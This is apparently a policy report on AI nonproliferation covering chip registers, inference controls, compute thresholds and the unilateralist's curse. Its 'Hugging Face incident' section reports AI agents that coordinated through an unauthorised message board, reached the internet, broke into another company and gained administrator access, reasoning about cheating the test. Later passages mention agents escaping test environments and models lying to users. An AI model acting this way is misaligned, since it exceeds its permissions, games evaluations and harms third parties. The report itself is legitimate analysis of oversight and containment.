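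People holding smuggled chips may hide them for fear of confiscation or prosecution, so a government would probably have to offer an amnesty. This problem may be smaller in China than it looks, because Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is legal there. A Chinese owner therefore has little reason to hide them from Beijing, but more reason to fear that Beijing will share the list of declared chips with Washington. A government that under-declares its own chips is a harder problem. Koopmanschap and Barten do not model how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement at home.

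A register makes declarations easier to check. Officials add up the chips that each factory has made and subtract those that owners have declared or scrapped to find how many are unaccounted for. The Megaspeed report used a simple version of this method when it compared imports with the chips Nvidia found on site. Doing this worldwide would require serial numbers and sales records from manufacturers, server assemblers and resellers. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include a register of chip locations. Some records for chips sold years ago will be missing, and a discarded broken chip looks the same on paper as a hidden one.

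None of the eight proposals includes buying chips back, although the cost would be modest for a large government. At Scher and colleagues' 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, a million H100-equivalents would cost roughly $31 billion. Grey-market prices can be one and a half to two times as high, which would bring the total to between $47 billion and $62 billion. A buy-back would mainly attract owners who want money. Someone who plans to break the rules will not sell, but would find fewer chips for sale and pay more for them. The buy-back would have to come after controls on new production, because otherwise dealers could buy new chips and sell them to the government at a profit.

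Scher and colleagues' draft goes furthest, as the only one of the eight proposals that would move chips into monitored facilities, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. The largest cloud companies already keep their chips in big data centers, which inspectors could monitor in place. Universities, small companies and others with more than 16 H100-equivalents in their own buildings would bear most of the burden. They would need space elsewhere, and at a kilowatt per H100-equivalent, a million of them require a gigawatt of power. They would also have to trust another facility's operators with their data.

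Location checks can help keep registered chips in place, but many old chips cannot support them, and officials cannot use them to find unregistered chips.

Intelligence agencies and police would have to look for any remaining chips, and they would have little chance of finding those scattered among many small sites.

### How delay raises the floor

Even a very thorough register misses some chips, and the number it misses grows with the total stock. The table shows how many H100-equivalents would remain unregistered at different levels of coverage if the stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year.

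| When the regime begins | Total stock | Missing at 95% coverage | Missing at 99% | Missing at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 20 million | 1 million | 200,000 | 20,000 |
| End of 2026 | 50 million | 2.5 million | 500,000 | 50,000 |
| End of 2027 | 125 million | 6.3 million | 1.3 million | 125,000 |

At 99.9 per cent coverage, the missing chips could perform 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year if the regime began at the end of 2025, and 1.6 × 10²⁷ if it began two years later. If better methods also cut the compute requirement threefold each year (r = 3), it would fall ninefold over those two years. Together, the extra computing capacity and the lower requirement would make the missing chips about 56 times as dangerous.

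Coverage could improve in the meantime, offsetting part of the growth. The five largest owners held 63 per cent of the world's AI compute at the start of 2024 and 71 per cent at the end of 2025, and large companies are the easiest to register. Newer chips may also have location checks. But officials would have to cut the missing share by 60 per cent every year to keep the number of missing chips constant while the stock grows 2.5-fold a year. Scher and colleagues list the spread of hardware among the developments that could make robust monitoring impossible if governments wait.

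Fast growth also makes it especially useful to start a register early. At this pace, chips sold after 2025 will provide 84 per cent of the world's computing power at the end of 2027. Governments could start recording new chips before they agree on rules for their use, and each year of records would leave fewer chips to search for later.

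## Whether the danger arises in training or in deployment

The danger from uncontrolled chips depends on whether their owners would have to train a model to cause harm or only run one, since running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. If harm begins only when customers use a model, a regime could control access without restricting training. It has to act earlier if a model can do harm before release, or if nobody can recall it afterwards.

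### Four moments at which harm could begin

A model could first cause harm during training, when the developer uses it internally, when the developer releases it to customers, or after someone steals or publishes its weights.

| When harm begins | Controls that act in time | Controls that come too late |
|---|---|---|
| During training | Compute limits, approval of runs, isolation from the internet, monitoring of the run | Tests of the finished model, release rules |
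| In internal use | Containment and monitoring duties that apply before release | Release licences, checks on customers |
| On release to customers | Safety tests, customer identification, filters on requests, power to withdraw the model | Searches for illegal training runs |
| After theft or publication | Controls on small clusters, limits on further training, defenses for likely targets | Filters, customer checks, security at the developer |

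A limit that stops the training run guards against all four, because the model never exists. It is also the bluntest control, since officials must apply it before anyone knows what the model could do.

A model has little opportunity to do harm during pre-training, when it only processes text. In reinforcement learning it takes actions, such as writing and running code, so it may reach outside systems if its isolation fails. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues addresses this risk by providing that inspectors could demand copies of a partly trained model and pause the run if they saw worrying abilities.

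After training, a developer may use a model internally for months. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, points out that the European Union's compute threshold requires oversight only when a developer places the model on the EU market. A company could therefore make its best internal model much more capable without outsiders knowing.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for AI developers. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks by running commands and using other software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to a research model OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI was measuring the model's hacking ability, with weaker safeguards than its public products have.

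The first signs appeared during training in May, when agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving one another messages and one reached the internet without permission. An OpenAI team noticed some of this late that month, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

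Testing resumed, and within days the agents had entered Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm three days later, and the company connected the two events on 20 July.

Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, reports that about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to carry out. In their written reasoning, the agents most often said that they aimed to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

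A rule triggered by release would not have applied to this incident, because OpenAI did not plan to release the model. Officials might have learned that the model existed through a reporting rule based on training compute, but that rule would have prevented the attack only if it also required containment or monitoring.

OpenAI states in its technical report that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe. If so, the company already had a suitable control but applied it only to those products. OpenAI's statement needs independent confirmation, since METR's investigation did not examine how well the safeguards worked and was limited almost entirely to the week of 7 to 13 July.

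The damage was far from catastrophic, and better isolation might have prevented it without any limit on training. OpenAI has since tightened isolation and monitoring, and it delayed some training runs. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI developers, and that Anthropic's agents have also escaped their test environments to cheat.

### MIRI's case for stopping before a dangerous model exists

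Scher and colleagues argue that governments must halt AI development before anyone trains a dangerous system. As long as existing models are safe enough to use, data centers can keep serving chatbots, and officials need only check that nobody is training a forbidden new model. Once a dangerous model exists, officials must also control what people run, which requires more invasive measures.

Deleting the model would not restore the situation before it existed. Barnett, also at MIRI, notes that the weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A developer might therefore delete every copy and still be unable to prove it to a rival government.

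Barnett defines dangerous models broadly, to include those that could substantially speed up AI research and those that someone could modify to do so or to cause catastrophic harm directly. A model that automates research could discover more efficient training methods simply by running. The next dangerous system would then need less compute, even if everybody obeyed the limits on training.

The argument that prevention is easier than containment is strong, but it applies only if nobody has yet trained a dangerous model. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models were not obviously able to advance AI research much just by being run. A year later, Barnett would still have let people run existing models. Allowing this is harder to defend under such a broad definition, because someone may find a way to modify an open model that looks harmless today. If a dangerous model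 is already available, a halt on training would still limit the number of such models, but governments would also need inference controls or have to accept the risk.

### How much hardware it takes to run a copy

Suppose a developer uses 100,000 H100s, the upper end of Barnett's range for a frontier model, to train a dangerous model with one terabyte of weights. The chips that run the model must hold all its weights in fast memory. Scher and colleagues put the memory of 16 H100s at 1,280 gigabytes, enough for the weights and 280 gigabytes of working data. Those 16 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025 and draw around 16 kilowatts, can therefore run one copy of the model.

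The training cluster could hold 6,250 such copies. Ord cites Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who thinks the chips that trained a frontier model could run "millions" of copies. The two figures count different things, because one set of weights in memory can serve many tasks at once. If each set of 16 chips handled 160 tasks at a time, the cluster could handle a million. The true number depends heavily on the model's design and the length of the tasks.

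The same arithmetic makes the missing chips much more worrying. At 16 chips per copy, a million H100-equivalents outside the regime could hold 62,500 copies. A register that covered 99.9 per cent of all chips at the end of 2025 would have missed 20,000, enough for 1,250 copies. Nobody would need to pool the missing chips, since each group of 16 could work alone.

Scher and colleagues' draft leaves 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored. These would take years to complete a forbidden training run, but they are just enough to run this model. Koopmanschap and Barten define the compute threshold for a dangerous model that already exists as the amount needed to run one copy. Satellite searches become reliable only at sites with about 600 times that much compute.

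Some harms, though, need more than one copy. A single copy might be enough to help a terrorist make a biological weapon, but automating AI research might take thousands of tasks running in parallel. Ten thousand parallel tasks would need about 1,000 chips if each set of 16 handled 160 tasks, or 160,000 chips if each set handled only one. In the second case, the violator would again need a very large data center, and inspectors could concentrate on those.

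### What inference controls would involve

Inference is easiest to control when the developer keeps the weights and customers send in requests. The developer can check who its customers are, refuse dangerous requests and close accounts. Scher and colleagues note that many companies already look for attempts to make biological weapons, but they doubt that this monitoring is comprehensive.

A regime that did not trust the companies would need controls at the data center. Barnett describes two options. Officials could look for forbidden work, such as weapons development or AI research, or verify that chips run only approved models.

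To find forbidden work, officials would have to examine what people ask a model to do, including confidential business and medical questions. Checking which model is running reveals less about users, but it requires an official list of approved models and cannot distinguish good uses of a listed model from bad ones. Either way, officials would also have to bring small clusters into monitored facilities if those clusters could run a dangerous model.

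Distinguishing inference from training is easier, though still imperfect. With the methods of 2025, training needed much faster connections between chips than inference did, so inspectors could allow inference and block training by installing slow cables. Training methods that need less communication between chips make slow cables less effective. Reinforcement learning may weaken this approach further, because generating attempts at a task looks much like serving customers.

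If none of these checks were reliable enough, Barnett thinks the last resort would be to switch the chips off and let foreign inspectors confirm that they are off.

### Stolen and published weights

Controls at the developer work only while the developer has the only copies of a model's weights. A thief could transmit one terabyte of weights in about 37 hours over a home connection of 60 megabits per second, or in less than half an hour at 5 gigabits per second. A rule that applied only on release would leave the weights without legal protection in the months before it, when nobody else had them and they were most worth stealing.

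Security measures also have to work against the model itself. During the July incident, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. The company later quarantined the research model's weights and tightened access to weights generally.

Ord thinks theft may become less attractive if performance comes to depend on large amounts of inference. A competitor who stole such a model would save the cost of training but would still have to pay for the chips to serve customers. That expense would probably deter a terrorist less, because a terrorist might need good answers to only a few questions. Extra inference could even help terrorists by making weaker, more easily obtained models good enough for their purposes.

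Publishing a model's weights has the same effect as theft, except that anyone can get a copy. The developer of a hosted model can withdraw it or block a newly discovered misuse, but nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded. Barnett describes the release of a dangerous model as "almost impossible" to reverse. Open models usually follow closed ones, so defenders may get some warning, but they have to be ready by the time the open model is released.

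Scher and colleagues accept that a regime could not stop people from using models that developers have already published. Their draft instead limits further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the limit for new ones. This limit would have blocked at least one important advance, DeepSeek's R1-Zero. Epoch AI estimates that the model's reinforcement learning used a fifth as much compute as the pre-training of its base model, and raised its score on a mathematics competition from 10 to 71 per cent. Scher and colleagues put the base model at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, six times the limit.

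Enforcement would be difficult. The 16 H100s that anyone may keep could reach 10²³ FLOP in about ten weeks, according to Scher and colleagues' figures, which assume 8-bit training. Better methods will presumably achieve more with that much compute.

### When inference takes the place of training

Rules based on training compute assume that a model's abilities are mostly fixed when training ends. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argued for such rules a few months before OpenAI introduced o1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before answering. Its performance on hard mathematics improved as it used more computation per answer.

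Ord cites an estimate that ten times as much inference can improve performance as much as three to ten times as much pre-training. On this basis, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below every threshold now in law, might perform like one trained with 10²⁷, which is far above them, if it used 10,000 times as much inference.

Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, tested this idea on public benchmark results and concluded that a model with a tenth of the training compute needs about 25 times as much inference to get the same score. But the token counts behind this figure, 1.6 million with less training compute and 111,300 with more, give a ratio of 14. Making up for a thousandfold difference in training compute would mean repeating this tenfold exchange three times, which would take between 3,000 and 16,000 times as much inference.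 Ord's figure of 10,000 is in that range.

Researchers disagree about whether developers can keep relying on more inference to improve performance. Ruiloba Portilla found that, in every half-year of data, scores levelled off as models used more inference, and models with more training scored higher at any given inference budget. Ord had also noted such plateaus and did not want to abandon training compute thresholds. Training seems to matter more on hard tasks. Of two OpenAI models released together, the one trained with nine times the compute gained five times as much from extra inference on a scientific programming test, although the smaller one gained more on an easier test.

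This evidence supports keeping training thresholds but lowering them to allow for some gain from inference, though it is too weak to show by how much. The data were sparse, many training figures were estimates, and the analysis did not cover repeated sampling, in which a user generates many answers and keeps the best. The amount of inference models can use productively has also generally risen. Ruiloba Portilla did the work on a MIRI fellowship, mentored by Barnett, a co-author of the draft treaty.

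Very heavy inference still requires many chips or a long time. If an answer normally takes a minute, using 10,000 times as much inference on the same chips takes about a week. An attacker with one important question could wait that long, even though a company serving millions of customers could not.

Reinforcement learning causes a different problem because it changes how much ability each unit of training compute produces. Epoch AI, writing with staff of Google DeepMind, compared GPT-4o with o1, which it believes OpenAI built from GPT-4o by adding less than 10 per cent to its training compute. The score on a graduate-level science test rose from 48 to 77 per cent. Part of that gain came from o1's longer reasoning at inference, but a simple total of training FLOP gives little sign of such a jump.

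Caparelli Piochi's *The Inference Gap* gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, which matched o1's reported performance after about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training, roughly a third of the European threshold. Inference was only part of the reason. DeepSeek also used efficient training methods, and OpenAI had already shown that such performance was possible.

Developers can also use inference to make better training data. They let a model reason at length, train a new model to give the same answers quickly, and repeat the process. DeepMind used this method to train its Go program, AlphaGo Zero, to predict the moves that a long search would choose, until its network could play at professional level without searching. As of October 2025, Ord had not seen any company make this work for language models. Ruiloba Portilla also found no direct evidence of it, but estimated that the cost of running a standard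 set of benchmarks was falling about 73-fold a year, which makes such data much cheaper to produce.

Compute thresholds could miss the computation used to generate training data. According to Epoch AI, the European rules count it, but President Biden's order did not. The draft treaty's definition of a training run includes reinforcement learning but does not mention data that a separate model generates.

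Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the most inference a customer can use per request and test for dangerous abilities at that level. This would work for a hosted model, whose owner sets the maximum, but not for a model with downloadable weights, because anyone who had downloaded them could let the model run for as long as they liked.

### The case for controlling use instead

Many people who study AI policy think controls should apply mainly to access and applications. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, for example, argue that whether a model is safe depends largely on the context in which people use it. The same model can write a company's advertisements or a fraudster's emails, and regulators can't tell from its training compute how people will use it. Rules on use can target the fraud without restricting the advertising.

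Tools strengthen this argument. Epoch AI points out that connecting a model to web search or a programming environment lets it do much more without further training. An inspector who looked only at the training run would not know what the finished product could do. Epoch AI and its Google DeepMind co-authors therefore suggest considering regulation of risky applications or whole organisations, alongside better compute measures.

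Rules for organisations would also deal with part of the problem that the Hugging Face incident exposed. They could require a developer to contain and monitor its models from the start of training, whether or not it planned to release them. Ord sees more reason for this approach if companies make internal progress that outsiders cannot observe.

For most harms, controls on use are probably the better choice. Fraud and bad medical advice do limited damage in each case, so officials can investigate and correct the rules. After a catastrophe, it would be too late to correct them, and the people most likely to cause one deliberately would ignore rules on use. Filters and customer checks still stop some of these people, as long as the only way to use the model is through a company. A government that relied on such controls would therefore have to set security standards for model weights and decide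 whether to allow each dangerous model to be published.

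## How many actors can build, and the chance that one of them does

Security standards for model weights and limits on publishing them protect the public only if every developer follows them. If a hundred developers could each build a dangerous system, one can cause a catastrophe even if the other ninety-nine behave perfectly. Therefore, how strict a regime must be depends on how many actors could build such a system and how likely each is to do so.

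### The at-least-one formula

Suppose n actors could build a dangerous system during the life of a regime, and each does so with probability p, independently of the others. Each refrains with probability 1 − p, so all of them refrain with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and

P(at least one builds) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each actor independently has a 1 per cent chance of building, the chance that at least one does is 4.9 per cent for five actors and 63 per cent for a hundred. To keep that chance to 10 per cent with n actors, each actor's chance can be no higher than 1 − 0.9^(1/n), which is about 0.1 per cent for a hundred actors.

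| Capable actors | Total if p = 1% | Highest p for a 10% total | Highest p for a 1% total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0% | 3.5% | 0.33% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 2.1% | 0.20% |
| 20 | 18% | 0.53% | 0.050% |
| 100 | 63% | 0.11% | 0.010% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 0.011% | 0.0010% |

If n actors can build and each has a probability p of doing so, the chance that at least one builds is close to n × p while that chance is small. With ten times as many actors, each has to be ten times less likely to build to keep the overall chance about the same.

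Actors differ in how likely they are to build, and the least reliable one can add more risk than all the others combined. If 99 actors each have a 0.1 per cent chance of building, the chance that at least one does is 9 per cent. Adding one more actor with a 20 per cent chance raises it to 28 per cent. Officials who can identify that actor gain more by watching it closely than by tightening the rules slightly for everyone.

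### The unilateralist's curse

Even well-meaning actors can have a high probability p of building. In 1859 Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia because he thought they could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains cases like this with a simple model. Several actors want what is best for everyone, and any of them can take a certain step alone. The step has a true value V*, which nobody knows. Each actor estimates it as V* + d, where d is a random error, and takes the step if the estimate is above zero.

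If V* is negative, an actor goes ahead by mistake whenever d is larger than −V*. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is smaller than x. Then

p = 1 − F(−V*) and P(at least one acts) = 1 − F(−V*)ⁿ

If building has a true value of −1 and actors' estimates of that value have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, a single actor will estimate a positive value and go ahead 16 per cent of the time. At least one of five actors will do so 58 per cent of the time, and at least one of ten 82 per cent. The average of ten estimates would probably be close to the true value, but the most optimistic actor decides what happens. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize.

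The curse is much weaker when the harm is obvious:

| True value | 1 actor | 5 actors | 10 actors | 100 actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | 58% | 82% | almost 100% |
| −2 | 2.3% | 11% | 21% | 90% |
| −3 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.3% | 13% |

These figures depend on the ratio of the harm to the errors, so halving everyone's errors has the same effect as doubling the harm. It would cut the chance that one of five actors builds from 58 to 11 per cent. A regime therefore has reason to fund research on how dangerous AI systems are and to share the results with every developer. Nobody has measured V* or the spread of errors for AI, so the model can't provide a forecast.

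### How well the model fits

Developers read the same research and may use the same safety tests, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. If half the variance in their errors comes from a shared source, the chance that at least one of ten developers acts falls from 82 to 54 per cent. For a hundred developers, it falls from near certainty to about 84 per cent. The number of developers matters less when errors are shared, but mistakes are harder to catch, because a developer who asks a rival for a second opinion may hear the same error repeated.

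Sensible actors would also learn from one another's restraint. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* models this with game theory. Each actor has a private signal about whether an action is good, and the signal is right, say, 75 per cent of the time. An actor's choice matters only if nobody else acts. In that case the others probably had unfavourable signals, so an actor with a favourable one has a reason to hold back. But if everyone always held back, an actor would learn nothing from the others' inaction and should trust its own signal again.

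In the stable outcome, actors with favourable signals act only some of the time, about 15 per cent in an example with 15 actors. By the same formulas, a harmful action goes ahead 43 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent if every actor simply acted on its own signal. Adding more actors barely changes the 43 per cent figure. If a harmful action is nine times as bad as a missed opportunity, actors with signals this weak should never act.

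So a large number of actors does not make disaster inevitable, as long as they reason this way. Bostrom and colleagues describe a similar strategy but doubt that people can follow it in practice. The game theorists' best evidence is a 2003 study that found firms bidding very rationally in federal auctions. Those firms could learn from earlier auctions, but a developer that misjudges a catastrophic system may not get a second chance. Actors also need a rough idea of how many others have faced the same choice, which they won't have if programs are secret.

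Deterrence can lower p, for example if states threaten to punish or sabotage a forbidden project. It works less well when nobody can tell who is responsible. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, model cyberattacks that are hard to attribute. They find that when one attacker becomes more aggressive, all the others attack more often too, because suspicion is more likely to fall on the aggressive one. Suppose ten actors each have an independent 1 per cent chance of building in secret. The chance that at least one does is 9.6 per cent. If one actor's chance rises to 5 per cent, the total becomes 13 per cent. If the other nine then rise to 2 per cent each, it becomes 21 per cent.

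Fear of rivals also raises p. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium fission might produce an enormous explosion, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he came to think the Germans were probably working on a bomb and told colleagues about the idea, which led to the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

Existing institutions often limit the unilateralist's curse. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects. The researcher should pass it on, because later trials exist to catch such problems. Many cities could also afford to cool the planet by releasing sulphates into the atmosphere, but it seems very unlikely that one would do so over the objections of the rest of the world. Armstrong thinks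 the curse matters most for new technologies, poorly regulated fields and small chances of enormous harm, and he expected future AI to combine all three. Governments have since begun to regulate AI, but they have nothing like the series of trials a drug must pass.

### Remedies and the case against deference

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which anyone who could take such a step alone should become more reluctant to take it, by just enough to cancel the group's bias towards action. In the case with five actors and a true value of −1, pooling their estimates and acting on the average cuts the chance of a harmful action from 58 per cent to about 1 per cent. A majority vote cuts it to 3 per cent, and letting one actor decide for everybody cuts it to 16 per cent, even if they choose that actor by something arbitrary, such as height.

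Actors who cannot communicate can demand a higher estimated value before they act. With four actors, the best threshold in the paper's example is 1 instead of 0, which lowers the chance of a harmful action from about 50 to 9 per cent. Such actors can also imagine how a vote would go, or defer to existing laws and customs. American microbiologists decided collectively in 1974 to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar the next year produced guidelines.

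A vote among AI developers would overrepresent optimists, because people who thought the technology too dangerous may never have built the means to develop it. People who aren't developers would bear the consequences without having a vote. A developer that intends to go ahead whatever the result could also vote, unless the others excluded it.

Deferring to the group can block good actions as well as bad ones. Bostrom and colleagues raise this objection themselves with the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought that nobody should leak them, so deferring to an imagined vote would have kept them secret. An earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), adds that conformity can help groups that are already powerful, such as a criminal cartel whose members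 would otherwise fall out.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further, arguing that people already face heavy pressure to conform and that another rule in favour of deference would slow progress in most fields. Its examples of people who did good by defying their institutions include the doctor Ignaz Semmelweis and the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov. It also argues that where caution is needed, as with weapons technology, people already understand the danger, and altruists acting alone are at most a small part of it.

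Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember lone actors' successes better than their failures. Even if lone actors have done more good than harm overall, that may be because they offset excessive deference, which has since weakened, at least in science.

The objection is persuasive for research and public debate in general, where a mistake usually does limited damage and others can correct it. It is much weaker for a training run that might cause a catastrophe, because a developer who waits for approval can still build the system later. A regime can require deference on those few decisions while leaving people free to argue against them. It also needs to protect whistleblowers, because enforcement against small hidden sites depends heavily on employees who defy their employers.

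### Who can build now

Epoch AI's search for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP covered seven developers known to have enough hardware for large-scale training: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. The list omits Anthropic, now one of the leading companies, so seven was a minimum. Heim and Pilz estimate that about a dozen companies own enough data centers for a frontier training run, which is probably closer to the true number.

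Forecasts usually count models, because developers announce them. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected how much compute the world would devote to AI, estimated the share that would go into training models for release, and divided that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts for the total number of models released, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets.

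| Training compute above | By end of 2026 | By end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 0 | 3 (0–8) |

Epoch AI later made a similar projection of about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. GPT-6 Astra may be one of the two models expected above 10²⁷ FLOP if its compute is at the upper end of the rough estimate given earlier. Kumar and Manning checked that their method reproduced the counts for 2020 to 2023, but this is a weak test because they had fitted the method to data from the same years.

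One company can release several models, so there are fewer developers than models. If each developer released four, the 81 models above 10²⁶ FLOP would come from about 20 developers. The concentration of compute also limits how many developers can train at the largest scale. If the largest run of the year uses half of all the compute spent on training released models, at most two developers can train at that scale, and if it uses 5 per cent, up to 20 can. Kumar and Manning considered this whole range plausible and expected more developers to reach the frontier.

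They also counted models relative to the frontier instead of a fixed threshold. The median number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest stays at 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028, so a regulator who cares only about the most advanced systems would have a fairly steady workload. But a nonproliferation regime has to cover everyone above the danger threshold, and that group grows as training gets cheaper, even if few actors can reach the frontier. According to Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models*, only two models had used more than 10²³ FLOP in 2017. By 2024, 127 had, and another 94 probably had.

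These figures leave out secret and unreleased models, and anyone who could build a model but hasn't. Hardware prices give a rough idea of how large that last group is. At about $31,000 per H100, the chips for a 100-day training run cost $900 million at 10²⁶ FLOP, $90 million at 10²⁵ FLOP and $9 million at 10²⁴ FLOP. Only large companies and governments can spend $900 million on chips, but thousands of organisations could spend $9 million. Many of those organisations would lack the staff to use the chips well.

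### Matching the regime to the number

If only two or three states can build, they can negotiate directly and watch each other. Lamberth and Scharre argue that arms control was easier during the Cold War because only two superpowers had to agree. They also found that states keep agreements mostly for fear that others will respond to a violation in kind. The threat of retaliation is clearest between two parties, since each knows whom to blame. Monitoring every pair of states separately means three pairs for three states but 190 for 20, so a larger group needs a shared inspectorate. A small number of states is reassuring only if each government controls the companies on its own territory.

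A treaty with many essential members faces the unilateralist's curse in reverse, because any one of them can block it. If each state independently has a 90 per cent chance of joining, the chance that all of them join is 73 per cent with three states and 12 per cent with 20. Drafters can reduce this problem by letting the agreement take effect once the few states with most of the chips have signed, and admitting others later.

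When there are only tens of companies, governments can license them. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, notes that the small number of frontier developers makes regulators' work manageable. Officials know the companies by name, and each has a business to lose. Licensing also means that a dangerous project goes ahead only if both the developer and the regulator misjudge it. If regulators wrongly approve one in ten of the dangerous projects that developers propose, the chance of a harmful action in the ten-actor case falls from 82 to 15 per cent. The benefit is smaller if regulators rely on the developers' own safety tests, because regulators will then tend to make the same mistakes as developers.

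If each national government licenses AI separately, the unilateralist's curse can recur among countries, since the most optimistic government may approve what all the others refuse. Bostrom and colleagues make this point about national laws in general. AI licensing therefore needs a common minimum standard, at least among the countries where a large training run is possible.

Licensing is inadequate against thousands of capable actors. If the total risk is to stay at or below 10 per cent, each of a thousand actors can have at most about a one in 9,500 chance of building, and no licensing office could vet applicants to that standard or find the actors who never apply. Kembery expects small, hidden and decentralised models to end the advantage of having few developers to oversee. A regime then has to reduce the number of capable actors by controlling what they need to build. If a chip register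 cuts the number from 10,000 to 100, each remaining actor can be about a hundred times more likely to build for the same total risk. If ordinary computers are enough, there is no scarce supply to control, and the authorities can reduce the risk only by monitoring the general population, as in Bostrom's thought experiment about easy nuclear weapons.

A regime may have to cover many more developers within a few years. If models become dangerous at 10²⁷ FLOP of training compute, Kumar and Manning's median forecasts imply that one or two developers will have built such models by the end of 2026, and perhaps seven to 27 by the end of 2028, depending on how many models each releases. An agreement between two governments could cover one or two developers if they were on those governments' territory. By the end of 2028, the governments would need a working licensing system and probably more countries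 in the agreement.

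## Careful developers who make mistakes and actors who intend harm

An agreement between two governments could let their own developers continue and block all others, or it could stop their own developers too. The choice depends on whether the governments fear misuse, where a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm, or misalignment, where a system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Trusted developers can continue if misuse is the only danger. But if the danger is misalignment that nobody can yet prevent, the strongest developers have to stop first, however good their intentions, because they are closest to building a system they cannot control.

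### Keeping others out or stopping everyone

Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, five states kept their weapons and almost all others promised not to build any. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a similar division for AI. States would continue to develop advanced systems but would cooperate to keep them from terrorists and small pariah states by tracking chips, guarding model weights, and encouraging AI companies to detect and block malicious use.

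A nuclear weapon does little harm, accidents aside, unless its owner decides to use it. Scher and colleagues believe a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at every mental task, would be dangerous no matter who owned it. Nobody can read a model's weights well enough to predict what it will do in unfamiliar situations. Current models cheat on tests and lie to users despite their developers' efforts to prevent it.

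On this view, if only cautious developers halt, the halt achieves little. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China also paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

Hendrycks and colleagues also take loss of control seriously, but they think voluntary pauses cannot end the race. They rely instead on states' fear that rivals will sabotage any AI project those rivals find threatening. So the two groups disagree about both the danger and what states would accept.

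A regime designed for one threat can fail against the other. Keeping chips from terrorists does not stop a licensed company from training a system it cannot control, and a ban on new large training runs leaves existing models open to misuse. Trusted developers could also misuse AI themselves. Scher and colleagues warn that one to ten people might control an aligned superintelligence, so a government that exempts a few companies still needs some check on the people who run them.

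### What moves each kind of actor

Careful developers want to avoid a catastrophe and will give up some profit to do so, but they can misjudge the risk. *Which Future?* (Nielsen 2026) gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear test in 1954. Its designers were experts with every reason to predict the yield correctly, but they expected 6 megatons and got 15. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation.

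Shared test results, incident reports and a licensing authority's second opinion make such mistakes less likely, and standards specify how much testing is enough. Liability also makes developers more careful, though it works better for moderate harms than for catastrophes. If a project has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $100 billion. But a company with assets of $500 billion can lose only those assets, so its own expected loss is $5 billion.

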